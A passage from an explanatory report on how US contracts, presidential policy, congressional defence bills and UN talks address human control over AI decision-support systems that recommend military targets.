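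Rivals would find it hard to check each other's compliance with any of these promises. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement would show whether a general decided to recommend a launch or copied the recommendation from a screen.

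### Limits set by AI companies

A company can restrict military use of its model through its contract. According to Liang, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

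Even Anthropic's terms left decision support largely unrestricted, since US forces were using Claude inside Maven at the time. What a limit on autonomous weapons covers also depends on how the term is defined. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. If an officer approves hundreds of targets without reading the files, a company and the Pentagon could disagree in good faith about whether the contract allows this.

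NSPM-11 reduces suppliers' influence further. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a model that forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. The memorandum allows waivers of up to a year.

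There are good reasons for part of this. A supplier shouldn't switch off a commander's software in the middle of a battle, and changing a model without notice would invalidate earlier tests. It also makes sense for elected governments, not companies, to set the rules of war. But "any lawful use" then provides only as much protection as the law does, and for decision support the law mostly requires officers to do what is "feasible" and leaves each of them to judge what that means.

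### Congress and the United Nations

According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing created no rule, but the annual defence bill would do more.

Liang describes the Senate committee's June draft as more detailed than the House committee's version. Under the Senate draft, systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near-miss records would give some indication of how many errors reviewers catch. The House version instead told the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind.

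Whether these records would cover Maven depends on which systems the final law includes. Liang describes the sections as applying to military AI as well as autonomous weapons, which is broader than Directive 3000.09. But the draft repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that it doesn't specify what that judgement would involve. An officer who approved a target in ten seconds could claim to have met the standard. The draft also relies on a Pentagon office for testing, and the administration proposed to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

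On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text negotiated from its own bill and the version the House had passed. The June provisions therefore indicate what senators wanted, but the final law may differ.

The United Nations discusses decision support separately from its negotiations on new rules. Governments and other groups met in Geneva in June 2026, under General Assembly resolution 80/58, for informal exchanges on AI in the military domain. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to focus on software that supports decisions to use force. The exchanges could clarify how Article 57 applies to such software, but they aren't binding.

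On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drawing up international rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Unless the drafters define autonomous weapons broadly, the rules will not apply to a system that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it. A state could then exempt a weapon from the rules by adding an approval button, even if the person pressing it had no way to check the target.
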